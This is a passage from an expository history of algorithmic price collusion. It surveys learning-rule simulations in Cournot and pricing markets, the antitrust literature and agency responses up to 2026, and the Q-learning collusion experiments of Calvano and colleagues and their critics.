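The cost to buyers can be estimated from the model. A buyer who would pay up to v gains v − p from buying at price p, which averages (1 − p)²/2 over all buyers. Over the myoptimal sellers' price-war cycle, this average is about 28 cents per buyer. With two Q-learners pricing between 44 and 50 cents, it is about 14 cents. Replacing the two myoptimal sellers with Q-learners therefore costs buyers about 14 cents each on average but earns the sellers only about 6 cents more, and the rest is lost because fewer people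 buy.

### Sellers that choose quantities

Meanwhile, economists were studying learning in Cournot's model, in which sellers decide how much to produce and the total determines the price. *Learning to Collude Tacitly on Production Levels by Oligopolistic Agents* (Kimbrough and Murphy, 2009) uses a market in which the price is 400 − 2Q, where Q is total production, and production costs nothing. Total profit is highest at 100 units, which sell for $200 each. Two firms that split this equally produce 50 units and earn $10,000 each. But if one firm produces 50, the other can earn the most, $11,250, by producing 75, which lowers the price to $150.

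In the Nash equilibrium of this game, the Cournot equilibrium, each firm produces about 66.7 units and earns about $8,889. Total production is 133.3 units, and the price is $133.33. If the firms produce fewer than 133.3 units in total, the price is supracompetitive.

Almost all the learning rules that economists had studied led to the Cournot equilibrium if they settled at all. One exception was a rule by which firms imitate their most successful rival, which lowers the price further, to marginal cost. In *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) found a rule that instead raises the price above the Cournot level. It is derivative following applied to quantities, with each firm changing its production by one small step at a time. The first version of the paper appeared shortly before Greenwald and Kephart published their pricebot simulations.

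Huck and his co-authors proved their own result for two firms, whereas Greenwald and Kephart had only simulations and informal explanations. With a little random noise in the firms' choices, production ends up close to a point where neither firm could earn more without the other earning less. If the firms have the same costs, this point maximises their joint profit.

The numbers from Kimbrough and Murphy's market illustrate the proof. Suppose both firms start at the Cournot equilibrium and both happen to cut production by one unit. The price rises by $4 and each firm's profit rises from $8,889 to about $9,018, so both keep cutting until each produces 50 units. One more cut would lower each firm's profit to $9,996, so they reverse direction and stay near 50. A firm that cut production alone would earn less, but these firms cut together and each sees only that its own profit has risen.

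It is harder to explain why firms that start out differently begin to move together. Suppose one firm produces 60 units and the other 30, and both cut output by one. The larger firm's profit rises from $13,200 to $13,216 because it sells more units at the higher price. The smaller firm's profit falls from $6,600 to $6,496, so it raises its output by one while the larger firm cuts again, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 units to 28. When both are expanding, the larger firm reverses first, which also narrows the gap. Eventually the two firms produce the same amount and move in step.

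A revised version, *Through Trial & Error to Collusion* (2000), describes simulations with two to ten firms and several kinds of demand and cost. With noise, every simulation ended at a collusive outcome. Without noise, every run with two firms also did, but about 7% of runs with five firms and 20% with ten got stuck in cycles away from collusive outcomes. When one firm took steps twice as large as the others', total production was still what a monopolist would choose, but that firm's share was twice as large.

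The final version, *Through Trial and Error to Collusion* (2004), stresses that this happens "despite the absence of any coordination or punishing device". The firms do not observe each other's production or even know that they have competitors. Their prices, like those of the derivative followers, are supracompetitive but not tacitly collusive in the strict sense.

The result also depends on details of the rule. The 1998 version includes a variant in which the size of each step depends on how much the previous step changed profit, and this variant led to the Cournot equilibrium in the cases that Huck and his co-authors solved numerically. According to Kimbrough and Murphy, a related 2003 paper by the same economists also found the Cournot equilibrium when firms took turns to move and each could see the effect of its own action. Both findings suggest that the high prices come from firms confusing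 the effect of their own moves with the effect of moving together.

A program could follow the rule exactly, but people do not follow it closely enough to produce this outcome. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Huck and his co-authors, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 80% of participants' changes in production, but total production was far from the collusive level. The experiment was not a proper test of the rule, since participants could change production by more than one step and mostly did.

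### Q-learning without memory

Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, simulated firms that used Q-learning to choose how much to produce in Cournot's model. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), the firms generally learned to produce less than in the Cournot equilibrium, although they usually did not reach full collusion. Waltman and Kaymak presented Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain how firms collude without punishment or explicit communication.

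Their 2006 report uses a prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game with the same conflict, to explain how this can happen. Each of the two players can cooperate, which corresponds to producing little, or defect. A player earns z by defecting alone, w if both cooperate, v if both defect, and u by cooperating alone, where z > w > v > u. The players do not remember each other's moves, so they cannot punish a defection, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both always to defect.

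Suppose u is 0, v is 1, w is 9 and z is 10, and the learning rate is 1, so that each entry in a player's table is the last payoff it got from that action. While both defect, a player that tries cooperating alone earns 0 and goes back to defecting. But if both try it in the same period, each earns 9. Both then keep cooperating, because their entries for defecting are still 1. Defecting alone would now earn 10, but neither player has tried it recently.

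Cooperation ends when one player tries defecting. That player earns 10 and defects again. The other player, who earned 0 by cooperating, switches to defecting too, and within a few periods both are stuck earning 1.

The long-run outcome therefore depends on which experiments are more common. To escape mutual defection, both players must experiment at once, and each appears to give up v − u. To end cooperation, only one has to experiment, and it appears to give up w − v. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an experiment falls exponentially with the apparent sacrifice. Waltman and Kaymak prove that, as experiments become very rare, the players almost always cooperate if

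w − v > 2(v − u)

and almost always defect if the inequality is reversed. Under the ε-greedy rule, the size of the apparent sacrifice makes no difference. Two simultaneous experiments are then always rarer than one, so the players end up defecting whatever the payoffs.

To check how much this depends on the learning rate, Waltman and Kaymak ran 50 simulations of 500,000 periods for each combination of settings, gradually reducing experimentation. The table shows how many simulations ended in mutual cooperation at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried.

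| Payoffs u, v, w, z | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | Boltzmann, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | 1 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results for a learning rate of 1 fit the theory well. At the lower rate, cooperation became rarer under the Boltzmann rule but more common under the ε-greedy rule when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection. With the second set of payoffs, lowering the learning rate alone reduced the number of runs in which the Boltzmann players cooperated from 49 to one. Waltman and Kaymak warned that studies that do not vary such settings may produce fragile results.

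Their proof also shows that Q-learners can settle on cooperation without playing best replies. The players in Waltman and Kaymak's model cooperate because their estimates of what defecting would earn are out of date, and they experiment too rarely to keep them current. The high payoffs come from incomplete learning, since a player with accurate estimates would defect. This answers an argument that Q-learners could never settle on cooperation here. According to that argument, once both players stop changing, each faces a fixed environment, so Q-learning must have found a best reply, and a pair of best replies is a Nash equilibrium. Consistent with this argument, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had found in 1996 that Q-learners without memory always learned to defect.

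### Firms that take the industry's profit into account

Kimbrough and Murphy wanted to know whether managers with realistic information could collude tacitly. They started from an experiment that Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich published in 1997, in which students wrote programs to compete in a two-firm market. The best programs rewarded cooperation and punished aggressive expansion, and earned more than they would have in the Cournot equilibrium. But the students knew the demand curve, which real managers rarely do.

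Kimbrough and Murphy's firms do not know the demand curve. Each firm follows a rule called Probe and Adjust. The firm keeps a base quantity for 30 periods and in each period produces a random amount within 3 units of it. It then compares its average profit in the periods when it produced more than the base with its average in the periods when it produced less, and moves the base by 0.7 units in the direction that earned more.

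When both firms measured success by their own profit, total production averaged 133.3 units over 100 runs, which is the Cournot quantity. With ten firms, total production also came very close to the Cournot quantity of 181.8. The firms' learning method resembles the trial-and-error rule of Huck and his co-authors, yet it leads to competitive prices. Kimbrough and Murphy attribute this to the independence of the firms' random changes. Over 30 periods, when a firm produces more, its rival is about equally likely to be producing more or less, so the rival's changes average out and the firm can measure the effect of its own. Under the trial-and-error rule, the firms' moves become synchronised, so a firm cannot separate the effect of its own changes from the effect of its rival's.

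Production fell to the monopoly level of about 100 units when both firms measured success by the whole industry's profit. The split between them was arbitrary, and one firm's average profit in a run could be anywhere from about $6,100 to $13,900. If only one firm used this measure, it kept cutting production to support the price until it had left the market, and its rival became a monopolist.

Kimbrough and Murphy therefore tried a compromise. A firm increases its output if it has been producing noticeably less than the average firm, and otherwise does whatever raises the industry's profit. The table shows approximate profits in dollars, with the row firm's profit first.

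| | Rival pursues own profit | Rival follows the compromise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm pursues own profit | 8,900 / 8,900 | 9,000 / 8,800 |
| Firm follows the compromise | 8,800 / 9,000 | 10,000 / 10,000 |

When its rival follows the compromise, a firm earns about $1,000 more by following it too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain by being selfish. The compromise is hard to exploit because when one firm expands, its rival soon does too, which Kimbrough and Murphy compare to tit for tat. Of the learning rules in these oligopoly studies, this one comes closest to a reward-punishment strategy, but Kimbrough and Murphy programmed the response rather than having the firms learn it. The firms also need to know the industry's total production and profit, which is more information than Probe and Adjust otherwise requires.

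With the compromise built in, even large groups could collude. In another version of the market, two firms moved 98% of the way from the Cournot quantity to the monopoly quantity, and ten firms moved 83% of the way. In laboratory experiments by Huck and his co-authors, with the same demand and costs, pairs of people moved about 34% of the way and groups of three about 7%, while groups of four and five produced more than the Cournot quantity. The simulated firms had an advantage because they agreed in advance on what a fair share was. Kimbrough and Murphy observed that if every firm thought it deserved 5% more than the average, they would fight over market share until they were all losing money.

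## How antitrust scholars and agencies took up the question

Competition lawyers began writing about pricing software around 2013, when shops could already buy programs that tracked rivals' prices and adjusted the shops' own. The lawyers started from the fact that American law does not prohibit tacit collusion on its own. A 2015 prosecution drew wide attention to the subject, although it did not involve tacit collusion.

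### The poster sellers

David Topkins worked for a California company that sold posters, prints and framed art. From about September 2013 to January 2014, he discussed prices with other firms selling posters on Amazon Marketplace, and they agreed to fix the prices of certain posters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), they then agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes.

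In *US v. Topkins*, Mehra (2016) explains that the sellers used commercial software that collected competitors' prices for a product and applied whatever rules its user had chosen. Topkins wrote code that made the software price the posters as agreed.

This was ordinary explicit collusion. People made the agreement by talking to one another, and it would have been the same crime if they had paid a clerk to change the prices by hand. Price fixing is illegal per se in the United States, so prosecutors need to prove only the agreement, not its effects. The case was also small. The plea agreement put the affected sales at $575,000, and the government recommended a $20,000 fine, the lowest in the guideline range.

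Even so, the case became part of the argument about tacit collusion. In June 2015 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that hosts discussions between competition authorities, published a paper on markets with few sellers. As Mehra reports, the paper cited legal scholars who feared that algorithms would make tacit collusion more likely, and added that, given the Topkins case, the concern was "not entirely theoretical". But Topkins and his partners had talked to each other and used software to carry out their price-fixing agreement, so the case gave no evidence that software could keep prices high without one.

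### Ezrachi and Stucke's four categories

Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee circulated a working paper on algorithmic collusion in the same week that prosecutors charged Topkins. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017), divides the ways computers can help firms collude into four categories.

| Category | What happens | Example | Position in US law, according to Ezrachi and Stucke |
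| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messenger | People agree on prices and use computers to carry out the agreement | The poster sellers | Illegal per se |
| Hub and Spoke | Competitors let the same algorithm set their prices | Drivers who use Uber's pricing algorithm | Illegal per se, or judged by its purpose and effects |
| Predictable Agent | Each firm separately adopts software that reacts predictably to rivals, knowing that others may do the same | Sellers of similar goods whose programs follow price rises and match price cuts | Possibly illegal as an unfair method of competition |
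| Digital Eye | Each firm tells a learning program to maximise profit, and the programs find their own way to high prices | Two self-learning pricebots | Unclear |

A hub-and-spoke conspiracy has a central party that deals with each competitor separately. In a 1939 Supreme Court case, a cinema owner approached eight film distributors one by one, told each about the plan and said that all eight had to cooperate. The Court held the owner and all the distributors liable. Uber's drivers each accept the company's algorithm, but they have not necessarily agreed with one another to fix fares. A court would therefore have to determine whether the algorithm's designers meant it to raise prices.

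The Predictable Agent argument builds on an older worry that sellers will not cut prices if rivals can match the cut at once. Software can also make raising prices less risky. Firms used to announce increases weeks ahead and wait to see whether rivals followed, much as the airlines did with their ticket dates. Programs could exchange several rounds of these signals in seconds. Ezrachi and Stucke add that programs do not get angry or fear prison. They also point out that agencies already oppose mergers that would make tacit collusion more likely, and ask whether the law should treat software with the same effect similarly.

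Speed alone probably matters less than this suggests, since hundreds of sellers could, by the earlier calculation, sustain the monopoly price even if rivals took a week to respond. The point about cheap signals is stronger, because such signals could help sellers settle on a common price.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act might apply, since it prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. But the FTC lost two important cases of this kind in the 1980s. Under the standard from one of them, it would need evidence that the firms agreed to use the software, had an anticompetitive purpose, or had no legitimate business reason for using it. A firm that bought pricing software to reduce staff costs has a legitimate reason. In the Digital Eye category, the firms neither intend nor can predict tacit collusion, so Ezrachi and Stucke think that even section 5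 would not apply.

### Mehra's robo-sellers

Salil Mehra, a law professor at Temple University, raised the issue in a draft in December 2013, before the Topkins case. In the published article, *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, he argues that automated selling creates two problems for antitrust law.

Mehra's first concern was that pricing software would widen an existing gap in antitrust law, which does not cover high prices that competitors reach without an agreement. The legal scholars Donald Turner and Richard Posner had debated in the 1960s whether it should, and the courts followed Turner, who thought it should not. Mehra expected more harm from this gap because software with a lot of data is less likely to mistake a fall in demand for a rival's price cut, and detects real cuts sooner. Fewer price wars would then start by accident.

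The second problem concerns evidence. Investigators look for intent and a "meeting of the minds", and they try to make conspirators afraid and suspicious of one another. Software leaves no emails about a plan to collude, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

Mehra found that most possible remedies would be hard to reconcile with current law. As a second-best solution, he suggested that the FTC extend its work on consumer data and privacy to cover price coordination. He also proposed that regulators and industry agree on norms for pricing software. He acknowledged that the software could cut costs and improve service, so a strict rule might do harm.

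### Salcedo's theorem

The economist Bruno Salcedo went further than these legal arguments about what algorithms might do, offering a proof that they must collude under certain conditions. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo 2016) outlines a model, dating from 2015, in which firms commit to pricing algorithms for short periods. From time to time, a firm learns its competitor's algorithm and can revise its own. Within certain parameter ranges, the firms' joint long-run profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium. This result is much stronger than that of the usual theory of repeated competition, in which both high and competitive prices are possible.

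The two disc shops from the start of this history show roughly why low prices cannot last in such a model. Suppose both charge $9, their cost, and earn nothing. One installs a program that matches its rival's price up to $15, which costs it nothing while the rival stays at $9. Once the rival can read the program, it knows that undercutting will win it no customers and that charging $15 will earn it $300 a week. It therefore raises its price to $15, and the program matches it.

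The program works as an offer that the rival can read and accept, so the model gives firms much of what they would get from a conversation. The model also requires each algorithm to stay the same while the other firm reads it and responds. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, asks how easily a program could decode a rival's algorithm and then work out the best long-run response in real time. The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis doubted that real markets would meet the theorem's conditions. Harrington points out, however, that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so algorithms might collude without them.

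### What the agencies said

In June 2017 the OECD held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion. Deng's *When Machines Learn to Collude* lists it among several signs of interest that year, along with speeches by FTC commissioners and an entire issue of a competition-law magazine, Competition Policy International's *The Algorithms Have Landed!* (2017).

Agencies were more willing to see a problem when firms shared an algorithm. In its background note, the OECD warned about firms that outsource their algorithms to the same IT companies and programmers (quoted in Harrington 2024). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority wrote in 2018 that prices could rise if a large enough part of an industry used a single algorithm.

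The US government's note to the OECD, which Harrington quotes, said that firms which independently adopted the same or similar algorithms were unlikely to be liable, even if this made them more likely to take one another's prices into account. In a speech in May 2017, Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, proposed replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" as a test of legality. If Bob may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell the firms what to charge, an algorithm may not do so either. The test works well for algorithms that act as hubs, but it gives no grounds for prohibiting tacit collusion by algorithms, because tacit collusion between people is also lawful.

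Margrethe Vestager, the European Commissioner for Competition, said in March 2017 that the idea of automated systems reaching a meeting of minds was "still science fiction", but that authorities should be ready if it became real. The following year, Germany's Monopolies Commission recommended that the government systematically investigate markets with algorithmic pricing.

### Harrington's case for banning certain algorithms

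Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed that learning programs could collude and asked what the law could do about it. In his example, the managers of two competing online shops each adopt a learning program. Neither knows that the other has done so or understands how the programs work. Eventually both programs charge high prices, and each manager is pleased with the profits and keeps the program.

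Harrington first argues that neither shop has broken the law. The Sherman Act requires an agreement. Courts have described this as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and nearly always want evidence that the firms communicated. These managers did not communicate, and since they did not foresee the high prices, they had no common scheme. The programs only responded to prices and other ordinary market data.

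Harrington also doubts that a court would find a meeting of minds between the programs. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that following rules is not understanding. Even someone who rejects this argument would have to show that each program understands that the other is keeping its price high because of a shared understanding. Some lawyers objected that programmers can build compliance with the Sherman Act into their software. Harrington replies that a program that coordinates only through prices already complies, because people may lawfully do the same.

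He then defines collusion as the use of reward-punishment strategies, which need neither communication nor intent. In his model, two patient firms repeatedly choose a high or a low price. A firm earns πc per period if both charge the high price, πn if both charge the low one, and πd if it undercuts a rival that charges the high price. If each firm responds to undercutting with T periods of low prices, undercutting does not pay when

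T > (πd − πc) / (πc − πn).

If a firm earns 4 by undercutting, 3 when both prices are high and 2 when both are low, the right-hand side is 1, so the punishment has to last at least two periods.

Harrington cites two studies as evidence that programs can learn such strategies: an early Q-learning experiment by Emilio Calvano and co-authors, and a 2005 simulation by Nobuyuki Hanaki and co-authors. The simulated players chose among 26 simple rules and came to favour those that had earned more. Four rules did much better than the rest, and all four start with a high price and switch to a low one after a rival's low price. But the game made collusion easy, because a player gained 1 by undercutting and lost 6 in each period of punishment, and the list of rules already included ones that punish.

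Harrington explains why courts require evidence of communication. If two petrol stations regularly raise their prices together, they may be responding to increases in the wholesale price, or one may be inviting the other to collude. Price data rarely show which explanation is right, because the strategies are in the managers' heads. If courts convicted firms on prices alone, innocent firms would distort their pricing to avoid suspicion, and guilty firms would have less reason to stop colluding.

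A pricing program's strategy, however, is in its code. Investigators can read the code, or feed the program data and see what it charges when, for example, only the rival's price changes. Harrington therefore proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms, whether or not their owners communicated or intended to collude. He suggests that section 5 of the FTC Act could provide the legal basis.

To choose which algorithms to ban, he would compare how often a ban catches collusive and competitive ones:

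likelihood ratio = Pr(banned | collusive) / Pr(banned | competitive).

Even with a high ratio, a ban may catch more competitive programs than collusive ones if collusion is rare. Suppose a ban catches 80% of collusive programs and 4% of competitive ones, a ratio of 20. If 200 out of 10,000 programs are collusive, the ban catches 160 collusive programs and 392 competitive ones.

Harrington was hopeful that a good ban existed, because the features that make pricing software useful, such as estimating demand and responding to market conditions, seemed different from those that influence rivals' future prices. He proposed to run learning programs in simulated markets, find properties that appear with high prices but not with competitive ones, and then repeat the simulations with those properties banned. One candidate was exact price matching, since he knew of no theory of competition that produced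 it. Hämäläinen has since provided one, a 2025 model in which a seller matches its rival's price without colluding.

The ban would not cover some high prices. Derivative followers get close to the monopoly price without looking at rivals' prices, so a test that changes a rival's price would find nothing. Harrington accepts that high prices without a reward-punishment scheme are not collusion, but buyers would still pay them. Testing would also be difficult, since it is hard to tell from some neural networks' code how they choose prices, and a program that is still learning may have changed since it aroused suspicion. He calls it an open question whether his approach is practical.

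### The sceptics' case

Harrington conceded that nobody had yet found autonomous programs colluding in a real market. Sceptics thought there were good reasons for this. Calvano and his co-authors, who disagreed with the sceptics, write in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019) that the sceptics considered genuine collusion without communication very hard even for the smartest programs, especially in markets subject to chance.

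Sceptics have reason to doubt that pricing programs can learn to collude without communicating. A program can learn that undercutting is unprofitable only if its rival already punishes it, and the rival gains nothing from punishing until the program responds by raising its price. The programs must also settle on one of countless possible schemes, with different prices and lengths of punishment, whereas two sellers who can talk could agree on one in minutes. Fluctuating demand can also hide a rival's price cut. The laboratory experiments by Huck and his co-authors, in which groups of four or five people failed to collude, support the sceptics.

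The economist Ulrich Schwalbe also criticised the simulations. According to Oxford Law Blogs, he objected that they did not use economists' standard model of collusion and that the overpricing seemed limited. The first objection is stronger, because in Waltman and Kaymak's prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the players could not punish each other. The second does not fit IBM's two Q-learners, which earned nearly the full monopoly profit.

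Sceptics added that prices might be high only because the programs had failed to learn the competitive equilibrium, in which case better software would lower them. This may be too optimistic, because a shop has little reason to replace a program whose mistakes keep its profits high, unless a rival's better program starts taking its customers.

Some lawyers doubted that the subject deserved so much attention. In 2017, Nicolas Petit compared the literature to science fiction, though he granted that it raised fascinating research questions. *Artificial intelligence and competition law* cites a May 2017 post by Thibault Schrepel titled "Here's why algorithms are NOT (really) a thing".

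Scepticism continued after experiments had tried to answer the early objections. ProMarket's *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet* (2023) stresses practical problems, such as how much a learning program's performance depends on its settings. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, argue that the algorithms firms commonly use are less worrying, and that better demand forecasts may make collusion harder, because a firm that knows demand is about to peak has more to gain by undercutting its rivals then.

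### The law in 2026

Most of the new lawsuits and statutes concern shared software and data, which fall under Ezrachi and Stucke's Hub and Spoke category. The best-known case involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Stucke (2023) told the US Senate that tenants and others had brought more than twenty private lawsuits since the news organisation ProPublica investigated the company in 2022. The software was then pricing about 8% of the country's rental homes.

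The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and to train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least a year old. These terms would not affect a program that learned from public prices alone.

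Competitors' use of the same pricing software is not by itself illegal under federal law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software, finding that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. The guests who sued had already dropped their claim that the hotels had also agreed among themselves.

Two states passed broader laws in October 2025. New York prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from two or more landlords. California's law, Assembly Bill 325, took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt such an algorithm's prices. An algorithm is "common" if two or more people use it and it draws on competitors' data.

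The part of the California law most relevant to independent learning agents is that a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms. This could help people sue firms whose separate programs have arrived at the same high price, but plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement to win. Section 5 of the FTC Act might apply to such firms even without an agreement, though the FTC's earlier defeats make that uncertain. Under the European Union's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its algorithm much as it is for an employee, but the algorithm's conduct must still amount to an infringement.

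Shared software and independent learning may also overlap. Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) argue that when sellers use several competing pricing services, those services could tacitly collude with one another and raise prices, even in markets with many sellers, where ordinary tacit collusion would be difficult.

Legal scholars still disagree about how the law should address tacit collusion by algorithms. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that antitrust law can already reach it, because the assumptions that justify tolerating tacit collusion among people do not apply to software. Schwartz (2026) considers antitrust law unsuitable because it could threaten useful business conduct, and proposes instead that firms using pricing algorithms have a duty of care. A firm could then be liable for using a program that was too prone to settling on high prices, even if the firm had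 made no agreement with its competitors.

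## Whether Q-learning agents really learn to collude

Sceptics doubted that pricing programs could learn from each other, by trial and error, that undercutting is unprofitable. Early simulations did not settle the question, because researchers measured prices and profits without showing what kept them high. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello designed an experiment to find out. They circulated it as a working paper in 2018 and published it as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Much of the later research repeats or varies their experiment, or disputes what it means.

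### The experiment

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. Each buyer chooses one of the products or neither, and firm 1's share of the buyers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ].

The 2 measures the products' quality, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and buyers switch more readily when this number is smaller. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.2229 each. At the monopoly price, about 1.93, each would earn 0.3375.

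Each firm has a Q-learning agent that chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The agents set their prices at the same time and remember both prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and each agent's table has an entry for each of the 15 prices it can choose after each pair, or 3,375 entries in total. The discount factor is 0.95.

In period t, an agent picks a random price with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of β, up to 0.00002, with each of 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. The combination they studied most closely has a learning rate of 0.15 and a β of 0.000004, so an agent still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods but only 2% after a million.

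A session ended when neither agent had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods. If the agents changed prices every five minutes, 400,000 periods would take nearly four years.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

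which is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price. For example, if both agents settle at 1.78, the demand formula gives each a profit of 0.323, and

Δ = (0.323 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.87.

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of settings, and 85% for the main one. Prices rose proportionally less than profits, because profit changes little near its peak. A price of 1.78 is only 68% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

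The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was 70% when demand varied strongly at random and just under 60% when a firm kept entering and leaving the market.

### Forcing one agent to undercut

Waltman and Kaymak's agents had already restricted output without any memory of past moves, so high profits alone could not show that agents were punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore let both agents settle on a strategy, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. From the next period on, both agents followed their learned strategies.

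When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, the other agent cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

This is because, under the demand formula, an agent that undercuts a rival charging 1.78 can earn about 0.355 instead of 0.323, a gain of about 0.03. In the next period both agents charge around 1.54 and earn about 0.25 each, so the first period of the price war alone costs the agent more than twice what it gained by undercutting.

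This test goes beyond earlier work because it shows what would happen after a price cut that the agents no longer make. Calvano and colleagues also checked whether the agents priced high when punishment was impossible or pointless. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than the spacing of the price grid could explain. With the discount factor lowered to 0.35, the agents cared little about later losses, and the profit gain fell to 16%. Across different settings, profits were higher where agents responded more harshly to a price cut.

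They considered whether prices might simply return mechanically to their earlier level after any disturbance. They argued against this by pointing out that a small forced price cut led both agents to cut further in the next period before prices recovered. The further cuts are consistent with punishment, but they are weak evidence against a mechanical return. The agents look up their next prices in a table, and nothing makes those prices move smoothly back to where they were, so a mechanical return could also begin with further cuts.

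Calvano and colleagues calculated how well each agent was doing against its rival's learned strategy. In about half of the sessions with the main settings, neither agent could improve on its usual prices, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of its profit. They took this as evidence that the agents had not merely failed to learn. However, the agents' strategies were very rarely best replies in every situation, including those outside the usual prices.

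### Sellers that take turns

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) argued that competing programs rarely change their prices at the same instant. In Klein's market, two sellers of an identical product take turns setting prices, as IBM's pricebots had done, and each agent responds only to its rival's current price. As in IBM's tests of Q-learning, the product costs nothing to supply and the monopoly price is 0.5, at which each firm earns 0.125. Klein compared the agents' profits with the profit of about 0.061 that the firms would earn in a competitive price-war cycle.

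With seven possible prices and 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where the agents' strategies were best replies to each other and profits were above the competitive level. In 241 of these runs, the agents charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one of those agents to undercut, prices spiralled downwards and then jumped back to the monopoly price after several periods, and the agent that undercut ended up worse off.

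When Klein allowed 25 prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Average profits stayed high, but prices usually cycled, with the same agent always raising its price first and its rival benefiting. IBM's two Q-learners had shared their profits unequally for a similar reason. In Klein's runs the average price was still supracompetitive, but one of the agents could have done better by changing its strategy.

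### Slow learning and chosen settings

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the experiment of Calvano and colleagues to two prices so that they could examine every possible strategy. An agent can charge the Nash price or the monopoly price. The two agents earn 0.2229 each if both charge the low price and 0.3375 each if both charge the high one. If only one undercuts, it earns 0.3679 and its rival 0.1180.

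Three kinds of strategy can be an equilibrium when both agents use them. One is to always charge the low price. Another, grim trigger, is to charge the high price until either agent undercuts, and the low price from then on. The third, win-stay lose-shift, is to charge the high price if both agents charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise, so a single price cut leads to one round of low prices before both agents return to the high price.

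Agents cannot learn win-stay lose-shift at the start, because a rival that still chooses mostly at random does not reliably reward or punish anything. In this market, the strategy becomes an equilibrium only when agents explore less than 29% of the time. With the settings that den Boer and colleagues used, exploration fell below that level after 12,308 periods.

Even then, like Waltman and Kaymak's players, the agents could escape low prices only if both happened to try the high price in the same period. The chance that both would experiment at once was about 2% at period 12,308 and less than 0.01% by period 40,000. The agents also had to repeat this success before a failed experiment undid it. Collusion was therefore slow to appear and became less likely as the agents explored less.

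About 41% of the 1,000 runs ended with both agents playing win-stay lose-shift, and 2.4% ended with both playing grim trigger. In 3.6%, both always charged the low price. The other 53% ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not come from collusive equilibria.

They also built an example in which the forced price cut gives a misleading result. Agents A and B each charge the low price only after A has undercut B. If A undercuts, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one, which costs A more than it gained as long as the discount factor is above 0.27. This looks like punishment, but the strategies are not an equilibrium, because B could undercut A for ever and A would never respond. Forcing B to undercut as well would reveal this weakness. With 15 prices, however, a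 strategy could have weaknesses that no single forced cut reveals.

Another objection is that the agents learn too slowly for collusion to add much to a firm's total discounted profit. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything that happens after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to that total, and the agents need at least 400,000 periods to settle. During the first 165, they choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than in the Nash equilibrium, but only because most of the 15 prices they can choose from are above the Nash price. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random pricing would earn 23% less than the Nash profit. A discount factor closer to 1 would make later profits matter more, but den Boer and colleagues found that collusive equilibria then became rarer.

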